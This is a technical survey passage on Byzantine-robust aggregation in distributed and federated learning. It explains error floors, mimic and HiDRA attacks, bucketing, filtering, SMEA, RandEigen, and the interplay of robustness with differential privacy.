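Fᵢ is the loss on worker i's data, and F is the average of the honest workers' losses. The server now minimises F, so ∇F takes the place of the true gradient. Earlier theory assumed that the variance of the honest gradients ∇Fᵢ stays below a fixed G² at every model x. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that this assumption fails even for least-squares regression. For example, suppose two honest workers fit one parameter x, and a data point (a, b) has the loss ½(ax − b)². One worker holds the point (1, 0), so its gradient is x. The other holds (0, 1), so its gradient is always 0. The average gradient is x/2 and the variance is x²/4, which grows without limit as x moves away from zero.

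They therefore use a looser condition, (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, which was already common in work on federated learning without attackers:

(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇Fᵢ(x) − ∇F(x)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇F(x)‖², summed over the honest workers.

G measures the disagreement that remains at the optimum, where ∇F is zero. B measures how fast the disagreement grows with the size of the average gradient. In the two-worker example, the variance equals the squared average gradient, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

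For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues give values that always satisfy the condition, including B² = 2L/μ − 1, where L is the largest curvature of any worker's loss and μ is the smallest curvature of F. This value can be larger than necessary. In the example, L is 1 and μ is ½, so the formula gives B² = 3, although 1 is enough.

### An error floor and a lower breakdown point

Suppose every honest worker sends its full gradient, without mini-batch noise, and the server uses an (f, κ)-robust rule with κB² < 1. Allouah and colleagues prove that the squared gradient, averaged over T rounds, is then at most

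κG²/(1 − κB²) + a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

The first part is a floor that more rounds do not lower. B raises this floor and also slows the 1/T term by the factor 1 − κB². Whether that slowdown is unavoidable is an open question.

The smallest possible κ is f/(n − 2f), and with that value the requirement κB² < 1 becomes

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

The corrupted fraction that training can tolerate therefore depends on the honest variance. The table gives this limit for several values of B, and the floor for the trimmed mean when 5 of 25 workers are corrupted.

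| B | Corrupted fraction must stay below | Floor on the squared gradient, 5 of 25 corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.33G² |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.50G² |
| 1.5 | 24% | 1.33G² |
| 2 | 1/6 | no guarantee |

No algorithm can do better than this limit, and the least-squares example is nearly enough to prove it. Suppose three workers, one of them corrupted, hold the data points (1, z), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their gradients are x − z, x and 0. If the second worker is corrupted, the honest loss has its minimum at z. If the first is corrupted, the minimum is at 0. In both cases the honest pair satisfies the condition with G = 0 and B = 1. The server receives the same three gradients in both cases, so it cannot tell which minimum is correct, and because z can be arbitrarily large, the error is unbounded. With four workers holding (0, 1) instead of one, B is 2 and one corrupted worker in six is enough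 to make the error unbounded.

In the full proof, too, f workers pull towards z, f workers pull towards 0, and the rest have nearly flat losses. Below the limit, G and B restrict how far away z can be. The resulting lower bound on the squared gradient is a quarter of the upper bound for a rule with the smallest possible κ. Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule with exactly that κ, but the trimmed mean has it, by the earlier counting argument.

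This breakdown point concerns the trained model. In each round, the trimmed mean's output stays within the range of the honest participants' values for any f < n/2, so the classical breakdown point does not capture this problem.

Allouah and colleagues found a similar limit in experiments. They trained a simple classifier on MNIST with ten honest workers, each holding images of a single digit, and up to nine corrupted workers that reversed their gradients. Four robust rules, each with an extra mixing step, failed to converge once more than a quarter of the workers were corrupted. The formula gives the same limit for B² = 2, but the match is only suggestive because other methods might still converge.

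The theoretical floor was also a reasonable guide to the error in a least-squares test with 20 honest workers when few workers were corrupted. When more than a quarter were corrupted, the predicted error was larger than the loss before training began.

Ruan and colleagues extend the floor result to mini-batch training. Momentum removes the κσ² term but not κG²/(1 − κB²), and they prove that no smaller floor for this second term can be guaranteed from κ alone either. In their CIFAR-10 runs with a ResNet-20, as in the MNIST runs described earlier, momentum helped under every attack, but training still did worse than plain averaging over the honest workers.

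Even if nobody attacks, any (f, κ)-robust rule can miss the mean of n honest messages by a squared error of f/(n − f) times their variance, according to a 2025 result that Ruan and colleagues recount. On the earlier list of 20 zeros and 5 ones, for example, the rule has to return 0 even if all 25 workers are honest and the true mean is 0.2. With mini-batch noise, such errors change from round to round, but the rule discounts a hospital with unusual patients in every round.

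### The mimic attack

In an attack Karimireddy and colleagues designed for this situation, all the corrupted workers send exact copies of one honest worker's message. No filter can remove the copies without also removing the original, and if the copies stay, that worker's data count several times over.

Suppose 20 honest workers hold two kinds of data, so that ten always send +1 and ten always send −1, and four corrupted workers copy the +1. The honest mean is 0, but the server receives fourteen +1s and ten −1s. The median and Krum therefore return +1 in every round, while the plain mean is only 0.17. Momentum changes nothing because each worker sends the same value every round.

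To pick a target in a real model, the corrupted workers watch the honest messages for about one pass through the data and find the direction in which those messages vary most. They then copy the honest worker whose messages lie furthest along that direction.

The table gives accuracy on MNIST with 5 of 25 workers corrupted and no momentum. The last column adds a step called bucketing, with groups of two.

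| Rule | Same data on all workers | Different data | Different data, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |

Every robust rule did worse than the plain mean, which copying barely affects. Centred clipping came close to the mean because it averages all the messages after shortening the long ones.

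### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

*Bucketing* shuffles the messages at random, averages them in groups of s, and passes the group averages to the robust rule. In the example with 24 workers, groups of two give twelve averages. Typically about six are 0, four are +1 and two are −1, so the median is 0, which is the honest mean. The median is 0 in 97% of shuffles.

Averaging within groups of s workers divides the honest variance by s, but each corrupted worker can spoil its whole group. With groups of two, four corrupted workers out of 24 can affect four of the twelve groups, so their share rises from a sixth to a third. With groups of three, they could affect four of the eight groups, and the median would no longer be safe. The guarantee that Karimireddy and colleagues proved for Krum and the geometric median with random groups therefore requires the server to choose s to suit the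 corrupted fraction. In their tests, groups of two were usually enough.

Bucketing averages updates across small groups of workers, which reduces the variance from differing data that momentum does not remove. When workers held different data, momentum alone was not enough against inner-product manipulation and the attack of Baruch and colleagues, and adding bucketing improved almost every aggregation rule.

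*Fixing by Mixing* argues that bucketing reduces the variance only on average over the shuffles, so an unlucky shuffle can leave the server vulnerable. In the example, this is the remaining 3% of cases, where the median is 0.5 or 1. The paper's alternative, *nearest-neighbour mixing*, is deterministic. The server replaces each message with the average of the n − f messages nearest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule.

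With 24 workers and 4 corrupted, each message is replaced by the average of the 20 messages nearest to it, including itself. For a +1, these are fourteen +1s and six −1s, so it becomes 0.4. For a −1, they are ten of each, so it becomes 0. The median of the new list is 0.4. This is worse than a typical result from bucketing, but it doesn't depend on a random shuffle that could favor the attacker. The variance of the honest messages falls from 1 to 0.04, while their mean moves from 0 to 0.2.

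If the four corrupted workers send 1000 instead, the 20 messages nearest to any honest message are the honest ones. Each honest message is then replaced by the honest mean, so the median is exactly 0.

In general, mixing lowers the coefficient κ of the median, the geometric median and Krum to the order of f/n, which is the best possible order. Without mixing, their coefficients stay above a positive constant however few workers are corrupted. With 1% of workers corrupted, mixing can therefore lower the floor κG² by a factor of around a hundred, ignoring constants.

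### When the floor disappears

The floor is zero when G is zero, meaning that a single model is optimal for every honest worker. Large networks can come close to this because they have enough parameters to fit everyone's data. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training then converges to the optimum if B² < 1/(60cδ). For the trimmed mean with 5 of 25 workers corrupted, this requires B² < 0.1. The later analysis by Allouah and colleagues, which assumes full gradients, allows B² up to 3. Karimireddy and colleagues also trained MNIST networks of different widths and found that B² was smaller in wider networks.

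Another way out is to stop asking for one model that suits everybody. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, split the model into a shared part, which turns inputs into features, and a small final layer that each worker keeps to itself. In every round a worker does the following:

1. It fits its final layer to one batch of its own data.
2. It computes the gradient of the shared part on another batch.
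3. It sends a running average of such gradients, which the server merges with a robust rule.

If one shared part suits all the workers, their gradients increasingly agree as training finds it. The bound of Toso and colleagues has no permanent term for differing data. The attackers' remaining influence comes from label noise and shrinks as each worker gets more examples.

This is consistent with the lower bounds, which apply to a single common model. The theorem applies only if the workers' data have that shared structure and each worker fits its final layer exactly.

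### Noise added for privacy

Gradients can reveal the examples that produced them, so workers with sensitive data may add noise on purpose. The usual threat model is an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but may try to learn about the workers' data from their messages. The usual standard is differential privacy. A random procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set O of possible outputs,

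P[M(D) in O] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) in O] + p.

A small ε means that the output hardly depends on any one example, and p is a tiny allowance for failure. To achieve this in a single round, a worker limits each example's gradient to length C, averages a batch of b examples, and adds normal noise to every coordinate with standard deviation

2C · √(2 ln(1.25/p)) / (bε).

The length of the noise grows with √d. For a million parameters, a batch of 256, ε = 0.5 and p = one in a million, the noise is about 83 times C, the maximum gradient length. With 25 workers, 5 of them corrupted, each worker would need a batch of about 12,000 examples to make the noise small enough for the trimmed mean's direction guarantee, even if the gradient had its maximum length.

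*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) proves that no rule can meet the variance-to-norm condition at every model once workers add privacy noise. The noise does not shrink with the gradient, even in a model that fits every example perfectly. Since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, the theorem means the proof of robustness no longer applies, but it does not show that training fails.

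*Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, an earlier paper from the same group, shows that meeting the condition while the gradient is still large requires either a batch size that grows in proportion to √d or a corrupted fraction that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with d = 25.6 million parameters, the first option means batches of more than 5,000.

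The paper tested a model with only 69 parameters and 5 of 11 workers corrupted. With batches of 50, training withstood either the attacks or the privacy noise alone, but the two together noticeably damaged it. With batches of 500, it withstood both together. The paper concludes that combining privacy noise with resistance to attacks is difficult in practice but not strictly impossible.

Guerraoui and colleagues then relaxed the condition so that it only has to hold while the gradient is longer than some radius r. Training provably reaches a gradient of about length r, but r grows with √d. They ran 2,295 experiments on networks of about 80,000 parameters, with 3 or 6 of 15 workers corrupted. Except in the mildest cases, matching the accuracy of private training without attackers took batches of at least 1,000 instead of about 50. Under the strongest attack and privacy setting, accuracy on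 Fashion-MNIST stayed well below 60% even with batches of 1,500, compared with about 84% with neither attack nor privacy. Some runs learned reasonably well despite violating even the relaxed condition, so the condition overstates the danger from the attacks known at the time.

### The joint cost of privacy and robustness

Momentum does not average away privacy noise when a fixed privacy budget covers the whole run, even though the noise is drawn fresh in every round. Each round reveals a little more about the data, so the noise variance per round must grow roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, which cancels the gain from averaging over them.

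Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, analyse whole runs. Each worker holds m examples, and the guarantee protects each example against both the server and the other workers. Leaving out logarithms, they prove that any algorithm that is both private and robust has a training error of at least the order of

d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G².

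The three error terms come from privacy alone, from combining privacy with robustness, and from attackers who exploit differing data. With f corrupted workers and d parameters, the second term is f/d times the first, so with ten corrupted workers and a million parameters it is a hundred-thousandth as large. This result is much more favourable than the 2021 papers suggested. Allouah and colleagues attribute the earlier, more pessimistic results to the 2017 angle condition, which is stricter than necessary.

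The paper's aggregation rule, SMEA, matches this lower bound for smooth, strongly convex losses when combined with worker momentum. It averages the set of n − f messages whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. This helps because privacy noise is spread evenly over all d coordinates, so its variance in any single direction is only 1/d of the total. For the coordinate-wise or geometric median, the extra error in the known bounds is d times larger, which makes it f times the error from privacy alone.

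Privacy and robustness conflict only when the workers do not trust the server with their data. A trusted server can merge their messages first and add noise afterwards, and Allouah and colleagues cite work from 2022 showing that privacy and robustness then reinforce each other.

The choice of rule still matters, because the noise must cover the largest change that one participant can cause in the output. If 13 workers send +1 and 12 send −1, one changed message can move the median from +1 to −1, but the mean by only 0.08. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, which protects a participant's whole dataset rather than single examples, notes that simply adding noise to robust rules does not guarantee convergence, because one participant can change their output so much. The paper also mentions methods for untrusted servers in which workers correlate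 their noise and come close to the accuracy possible with a trusted server. Workers could also encrypt their messages, but computing a robust rule on encrypted messages takes too much computation to be practical. *Giskard* (2026), on decentralised learning, distinguishes noise that each party adds to its own message from noise that a group of parties adds to the merged result.

*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) again finds one error term from privacy, one from robust aggregation and one from their combination. All of these results concern training loss. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) examines whether the same trade-off holds for the gap between training loss and loss on new data, and reports that stronger privacy does not always move this gap in the same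 direction.

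## How the gap grows with the number of parameters, 2016–2025

Privacy noise has a large total variance but very little in any single direction, and SMEA uses this to limit the error the noise causes. Mini-batch noise in a large model can be spread out in the same way. Rules that handle one coordinate at a time, or that only measure distances between whole messages, don't use this property, and the shift they allow an attacker to cause can grow with the square root of the number of parameters d. Computer scientists found efficient ways to remove that growth in 2016, but applying them to neural networks has been harder.

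### Small shifts in a million coordinates

Suppose a model has a million parameters, and the noise in honest messages is independent across parameters, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each. An honest message is then about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10 away from the honest mean. A direction is a vector u of length 1, and the position of a message v along it is ⟨u, v⟩. Along any direction fixed in advance, such as a coordinate axis or the diagonal that weights every parameter equally, honest messages have a standard deviation of only 0.01.

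If 100 of 1000 workers attack the coordinate-wise median, they can shift each coordinate by 0.14 standard deviations, or 0.0014. Doing so in all million coordinates moves the output by 0.0014 × √1,000,000 = 1.4. The attackers only need to send the honest mean plus 0.002 in every coordinate. Their messages are then at distance 2 from the honest mean, while a typical honest message is at distance 10. But along the diagonal, the honest messages lie within a few hundredths of the honest mean and the corrupted ones are still 2 away, so a server that projected the messages onto that direction could separate the two groups without error.

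By Huber's argument, no shift-equivariant rule can guarantee a bias below 0.0014 here. The median's worst-case bias is a thousand times that bound, and it would be ten thousand times the bound with 100 million parameters and the same noise in each.

### One large coordinate, and how Bulyan limits it

Rules based on distance can also let through a large error in a single coordinate. A corrupted worker can send the honest mean with an error of 10 added to one coordinate. Squared distances add up over coordinates, so this message is about 14 from each honest message, which is also the distance between two honest messages. Krum can therefore select it, even though the error in that coordinate is √d = 1000 honest standard deviations.

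El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault identified this problem in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), and argued that a proof of convergence is not enough for neural networks. A non-convex loss has many points where the gradient is zero, and some are much worse than others. An attacker with this much room in one parameter may be able to steer the model to one of the worse points.

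*Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) turned the argument into two definitions. A rule is weakly resilient if training converges to some point where the gradient is zero. It is strongly resilient if, in addition, each coordinate of the output is on average within order 1/√d of some honest message's value. When the total noise is fixed, the honest noise per coordinate also shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so strong resilience keeps the error in each coordinate on the scale of the honest noise.

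Bulyan achieves this in its second step. Krum has already collected n − 2f messages, and in each coordinate the server averages the n − 4f values nearest their median. At most f of the collected messages are corrupted, a minority because n ≥ 4f + 3, so the median lies within the honest range. At least n − 3f of the collected values are honest, which is more than the server keeps. No value it keeps can therefore be further from the median than the furthest honest one, which rules out an error of 10 in a single coordinate.

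Small shifts in every coordinate can get past Bulyan. Baruch and colleagues expected this because such shifts get past Krum and the trimmed mean separately, and Bulyan combines the two. In their main experiment, the calculated shift under Bulyan was 0.83 standard deviations per coordinate. With a million parameters and a standard deviation of 0.01 in each, the shift is a vector of length 8.3. According to Guerraoui and colleagues, Bulyan also keeps Krum's original condition on the noise, so with 25 workers, 5 of them corrupted, its direction guarantee still requires a gradient longer than 11.3σ.

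The 2019 paper offers some reassurance about weakly resilient rules. It argues that an attacker must collect every honest message and solve a regression problem to find the most harmful message that such a rule accepts, which it estimates would take about 10²⁰ operations per step for 100 workers and a billion parameters. But the attack of Baruch and colleagues needs only the means and standard deviations of the corrupted workers' own gradients, which take almost no computation.

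### Filtering along the direction of largest variance

Statisticians already had a rule whose bias does not grow with d, the Tukey median. It is the point with the greatest depth, where a point's depth is the smallest share of the messages that lies on one side of any flat boundary through it. With one parameter, it is the ordinary median. Zhu and colleagues show that for normal noise its worst-case bias is of order δ times the largest standard deviation in any direction.

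The Tukey median has a lower breakdown point than the coordinate-wise median, which tolerates almost half the workers being corrupted in any dimension. For symmetric distributions in two or more dimensions, the Tukey median's breakdown point is one third when the attacker can only add messages. If the attacker can also replace honest messages, it drops to one quarter in three or more dimensions. Without symmetry it is 1/(d + 1) in d dimensions. Ranking the two rules by breakdown point would therefore favour the coordinate-wise median, even though it lets an attacker push the result a thousand times as far in the example above. The Tukey median is also impractical, because the best known algorithms take time exponential in d.

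Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, gave the first efficient algorithms whose error does not depend on d. Lai, Rao and Vempala published a related method the same year, but its error still grew slightly with d.

The idea behind filtering is that corrupted messages cannot move the mean far without raising the variance in the direction of the move. Suppose a fraction δ of the messages all sit at a distance D from the honest mean along a direction u, and honest messages have variance s² along u. The plain mean then shifts by δD, and the variance along u becomes

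(1 − δ)s² + δ(1 − δ)D².

In the million-parameter example, if 10% of the workers send the honest mean plus 0.01 in every coordinate, then D = 10, the mean shifts by 1, and the variance along the diagonal rises from 0.0001 to about 9.

A server can use this as follows:

1. It computes the mean of the messages and the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is below a threshold, usually a small multiple of the largest honest variance, it returns the mean.
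3. Otherwise it removes messages that lie far from the mean along that direction, or gives them less weight, and starts again.

When the server stops, no direction has a large variance, so by the formula above the remaining corrupted messages can shift the mean by only about √δ times the largest directional standard deviation, a bound that does not include the number of parameters. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) shows that filtering needs only a limit on the variance in every direction, and that its error is the best possible up to a constant factor. For normal noise, Diakonikolas and colleagues get an error nearly proportional to δ.

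These theorems assume many messages. For normal noise with a known covariance, the 2017 paper's theorem requires on the order of d/δ² messages, leaving out logarithms. With a million parameters and 10% corruption, that is about 100 million, and a training server has far fewer workers. With only 900 honest messages, chance alone makes some directions much more variable than others. A standard formula for random matrices puts the largest variance at about 0.12 instead of 0.0001. The corrupted workers' variance of 9 would still stand out, but an attacker could hide a smaller push.

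### Spectral robustness and SMEA

The definition of (f, κ)-robustness compares the squared error with the total honest variance. Allouah and colleagues replaced this in 2023 with the largest variance in any direction. For every list of messages and every set S of n − f of them, the rule must satisfy

The bound is ‖A − v̄_S‖² ≤ κ · λ(S), where λ(S) is the largest variance of the messages in S along any direction u, computed as (1/(n − f)) · Σ_{i∈S} ⟨u, vᵢ − v̄_S⟩².

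λ(S) is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of S, also called its spectral norm. The total variance is the sum of the variances along d perpendicular directions, so it is at least λ(S), and a rule that meets the spectral version also meets the ordinary one with the same κ. The smallest possible κ is again f/(n − 2f), because the list of zeros and ones that proves this limit has only one parameter, where the two versions agree.

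The improvement from the spectral version depends on the number of workers as well as on d. A set of n − f messages varies in at most n − f − 1 perpendicular directions, so λ(S) is at least the total variance divided by n − f − 1. With 25 workers, 5 of them corrupted, the distance in the guarantee can shrink by a factor of at most √19, about 4.4, even for a billion parameters. The distance barely shrinks if the honest workers disagree mainly along one direction, as two groups of hospitals with different patients might.

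SMEA (smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging) meets the spectral definition by averaging S*, the set of n − f messages with the smallest λ. S* shares at least n − 2f messages with the honest set S, and the average of those shared messages is at most √(f/(n − 2f)) standard deviations from the average of either set in any direction. Since λ(S*) is no larger than λ(S), the averages of S* and S are at most 2√(f/(n − 2f)) · √λ(S) apart. This gives κ ≤ 4f/(n − 2f), four times the minimum.

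With 100 of 1000 workers corrupted, that κ is 0.5. In the million-parameter example, SMEA's output is then within about 0.24 of the honest mean, whereas the trimmed mean is only guaranteed to be within 3.5. The honest mean is typically 0.33 away from the true gradient.

No server could run SMEA on 1000 workers with 100 corrupted, because SMEA has to examine every possible set of honest workers. There are 53,130 such sets with 25 workers and 5 corrupted, and in the larger case the number has about 140 digits.

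In some cases, SMEA's squared error can approach four times the honest variance. Suppose eight honest workers send +1, eight send −1, and eight corrupted workers send 2. The honest mean is 0 and the honest variance is 1. The eight 2s and the eight +1s together have a variance of only 0.25, so SMEA averages those and returns 1.5. If the corrupted workers instead send a value just below 3, the output approaches 2 and the squared error approaches 4. With the same honest values, the trimmed mean never exceeds 1, whatever the corrupted workers send.

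*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) uses a construction of this kind to study how much a trained model depends on a single training example. Corrupted workers see every honest message, so they can wait for a tiny change caused by one example and then switch to a very different message. When at least a third of the workers are corrupted, this can make two training runs that differ in one example drift further apart with every round. If workers can only corrupt their own training data, they cannot do this, and the extra dependence on a single example is of the smaller order f/(n − f).

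### Splitting the vector into blocks

Filtering avoids SMEA's search over sets, but the server still has to find the direction of largest variance. The textbook method builds a d × d covariance matrix, which has about 2.9 trillion entries for a network with 1.7 million parameters. Implementations therefore cut each message into blocks of 1000 coordinates, filter each block separately and join the results.

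*Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) showed that these blocks bring back the dependence on d. In its attack, HiDRA, all corrupted workers send the same vector in each block. To build this vector, they shift the block's honest mean backwards along its own direction, as in inner-product manipulation, until the variance is just below the filter's threshold, so the filter removes nothing.

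A common threshold is √20, or about 4.5, times the largest honest variance s². By the variance formula, if 20% of the workers are corrupted, they can offset their values by about 4.8s without exceeding this threshold, which shifts the mean of the block by 0.96s. The squared shifts of separate blocks add up, so with c blocks the total shift is 0.96s · √c. The 1.7-million-parameter network has 1700 blocks, so its total shift is about 41 times that of one block. If the server filtered the whole vector at once, the same attack would produce a variance about 1400 times the threshold.

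Choudhary and colleagues tested the HiDRA attack with 100 workers, 20 of them corrupted, who all drew from the same data. Against blockwise filtering, it lowered accuracy from 94% to 7% on MNIST, by 70 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and by 62 on CIFAR-10. Earlier attacks lowered accuracy by less than 5 points in the same setting. When the attackers saw only their own workers' honest updates, accuracy fell by 86, 65 and 26 points, respectively. The measured shift also grew with the number of parameters almost exactly as predicted in theory.

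The attack also reaches the theoretical limit without blocks, where the shift is of order √δ and does not grow with d. The guarantee for filtering is therefore tight in that setting, and no better analysis could remove this error.

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the computing problem is fundamental. They construct inputs for which a fast aggregation rule with a dimension-free guarantee would also reveal the direction of largest variance, so the server cannot avoid that computation. But they note that approximate methods for finding the direction take time proportional to n²d, which is practical when n is small. After subtracting the messages' mean, the server can use the n × n table of their inner products, which has the same largest eigenvalue as the d × d table, up to scaling. For 100 workers and 1.7 million parameters, this takes about 17 billion multiplications, which a graphics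 card can do in well under a second. A server with a few hundred workers therefore does not need blocks, and HiDRA's most dramatic results are evidence against using blocks rather than against filtering in general.

### Filtering with random projections

Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, replaced both the blocks and the fixed threshold. Their method, RandEigen, works as follows:

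1. The server multiplies every message by the same random matrix, which reduces it to about 100 · log d numbers, or some 1400 for a million parameters. Distances between messages stay nearly the same.
2. It finds the approximate direction of largest variance among the short vectors by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random starting vector by the covariance matrix.
3. It removes each message with a probability proportional to its distance from the mean along that direction. The furthest message always goes.
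4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the largest variance stops changing, or until it reaches a limit on the number of rounds or removed messages.
5. It averages the original, full-length versions of the messages that remain.

The running time is proportional to nd, apart from logarithmic factors. The server needs to know the corrupted fraction δ in advance, but not the honest variance.

The theorem assumes that δ is at most 1/12. It also assumes that the honest messages are "stable", meaning roughly that leaving out a few of them changes their mean and variance only a little. With the constants that Lee and colleagues use, every list of honest messages meets this condition. They then prove that the expected distance from the honest mean is at most

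√20 · (2/δ + 2) · √λ(S).

This bound does not depend on d, but its constants are large. At 5% corruption, the factor in front of √λ(S) is 188, and it grows as δ falls, even though fewer attackers should do less harm. Since λ(S) is at least the total variance divided by the number of honest workers, the bound can be smaller than the typical error of a single honest message only with more than about 35,000 honest workers. The proof therefore shows how the error scales, but gives little information about its size in a run with 100 workers.

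RandEigen performed far better in the tests than its bound guarantees. Lee and colleagues used 20% corruption, which is above the theorem's limit. They trained image classifiers with 100 workers, and fine-tuned the language model BERT with 20 workers to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The table shows accuracy under the HiDRA attack.

| Task | Plain mean, no attack | Plain mean | Filtering in blocks | RandEigen |
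|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.5% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.1% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 76.8% |
| Film reviews | 94.5% | 44.8% | 43.7% | 92.7% |

RandEigen took about 2 seconds per aggregation, compared with more than 30 for blockwise filtering. Without an attack, it lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. It also withstood several backdoor attacks, and in other tests it kept working until about a third of the workers were corrupted.

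Testing against HiDRA favours RandEigen, because HiDRA works by staying just below a fixed threshold, which RandEigen does not have. The other attacks tested were not designed against this kind of defence either. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attack that biases each step only slightly might still do harm over a whole run.

A rough calculation for the million-parameter example, with 20 of 100 workers corrupted, suggests how large such a bias could be. Among the 80 honest messages, chance alone produces a direction with a variance of about 1.3. The corrupted workers can choose any direction and sit 2.8 from the honest mean before the variance in that direction exceeds that level. This shifts the mean by about 0.56, compared with 3.2 for the coordinate-wise median. The honest mean's random error is about 1.1, but it changes direction every round, while the attackers can push the same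 way each time.

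## How large the gap is under realistic conditions

In most of the attacks so far, the attacker controlled between 10% and 49% of the workers and often saw every honest message. When the workers are millions of phones, an attacker is unlikely to do either. In theory, the gap is small when corruption is rare. With 1% of workers corrupted and normal noise, the median's worst-case bias is 0.013σ, about a tenth of the random error left after averaging 50 honest messages. A bias of that size in the same direction every round would still exceed the accumulated noise after about 125 rounds. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how rare corruption is and whether it stays rare in every round.

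### Federated learning on phones

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) puts the realistic share of corrupted phones at 0.1% or less for attackers who only tamper with training data, and 0.01% or less for those who send arbitrary messages. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so the 25% that some attack papers assume would mean 250 million phones. Sending arbitrary messages requires breaking into each phone and staying there undetected. At the paper's price of about $25 per phone, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, not counting engineering.

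"Back to the Drawing Board" simulated three tasks with 1,000 to 34,000 workers, of which the server picked 25 or 50 at random in each round. The attacks included those of Baruch and colleagues, Fang and colleagues, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, plus a stronger new one that trains the model in the wrong direction and then scales the result to get past the server's rule. With a robust rule and a realistic share of corrupted workers, no attack lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. In most settings, the drop stayed below one point even with 1% of workers corrupted.

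A steady push needs time to do harm, so another experiment ran for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of workers corrupted. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy. Norm-bounding, which only shortens messages above a set length, lost less than 5%. But at 0.1%, a corrupted worker appears in at most about one round in twenty, so the experiment tested a very intermittent push.

The study's claim that plain averaging is also safe is weaker. The introduction reports that arbitrary messages from 0.01% of workers lowered accuracy on handwritten characters by ten points, while the results section gives about two. The study also defines accuracy under attack as the highest accuracy in any round. One enormous message can destroy an averaged model, so this definition measures how good the model became before the server first picked a corrupted worker. With 34,000 workers and 50 picked per round, that happens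 after about 200 rounds on average. A server that picks 5,000 workers per round, a size the paper mentions for real systems, would include a corrupted one in about 39% of rounds.

Picking workers at random also takes away worker momentum, the best defence against steady pushes. With 34,000 workers and 50 picked per round, each worker is picked once every 680 rounds on average, so it has no recent gradients to average.

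### The 2026 study of federated learning "in the wild"

The March 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, who object to assuming 20% corruption, makes a similar case with quite different experiments.

| | 2021 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in total | 1,000 to 34,000 | 100 |
| Workers per round | 25 or 50 | 10 |
| Share corrupted | up to 0.1% called realistic, up to 10% tested | 1% to 10% |
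| Aggregation rules | mean, norm-bounding, Multi-Krum, trimmed mean | mean only |
| Reported harm | lower overall accuracy | backdoors |
| Attacks inside honest variance | tested | implemented, but no results given |

Backdoors that worked almost everywhere in an idealised setting became erratic when workers had different data, different computing power and unreliable connections. On hospital records, an attack that hides its trigger in rare kinds of input kept working, while three others mostly failed. On shopping records, one attack reached a high success rate at only one share of corrupted workers, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same share, so the operator would have noticed. Several attacks still succeeded on images and text.

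These results are for plain averaging, which has no guarantee, so they don't measure the gap between a guarantee and the protection it gives. The choice of plain averaging does reflect practice. Of the 14 federated learning platforms the study surveyed, only three list a robust rule, in each case Krum or Bulyan. Seven support secure aggregation, in which the server learns only the sum of the workers' messages and so can compute nothing but a mean.

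*Giskard* describes a way around this obstacle. Small committees of workers find an approximate median by asking everyone encrypted yes-or-no questions, such as whether their value is below 0.5, and then narrowing the range. Only noisy counts of the answers become public. A corrupted worker can change each count by at most one, so the method keeps both the median's protection and its bias. The experiments went up to a million participants.

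### Guessing the number of corrupted workers

The trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum all require f, the number of corrupted workers, as an input. In the 2021 study, the trimmed mean discards as many values at each end as there are corrupted workers in that round, a number no real server knows.

*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) shows that the error can be unlimited if the server underestimates the number of corrupted workers. For example, suppose 5 of 100 workers are corrupted and the server trims four values at each end. If all five send the same huge number M, one copy survives and moves the average of the remaining 92 values by about M/92.

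If the guess is too high, the guarantee still holds but becomes weaker. The smallest possible κ is then

f̂/(n − f − f̂).

For example, suppose the server guesses that 30 workers are corrupted and receives 30 zeros and 70 ones, including ones from the five workers that are actually corrupted. The trimmed mean discards 30 values at each end and returns 1, while the honest mean is 65/95 = 0.68. The squared error is 0.46 times the honest variance, which exactly matches the formula.

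The 2025 paper shows that Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a factor of 84 of this limit. The trimmed mean reaches it exactly, because the earlier counting argument for its κ* also works when the guess f̂ is above f.

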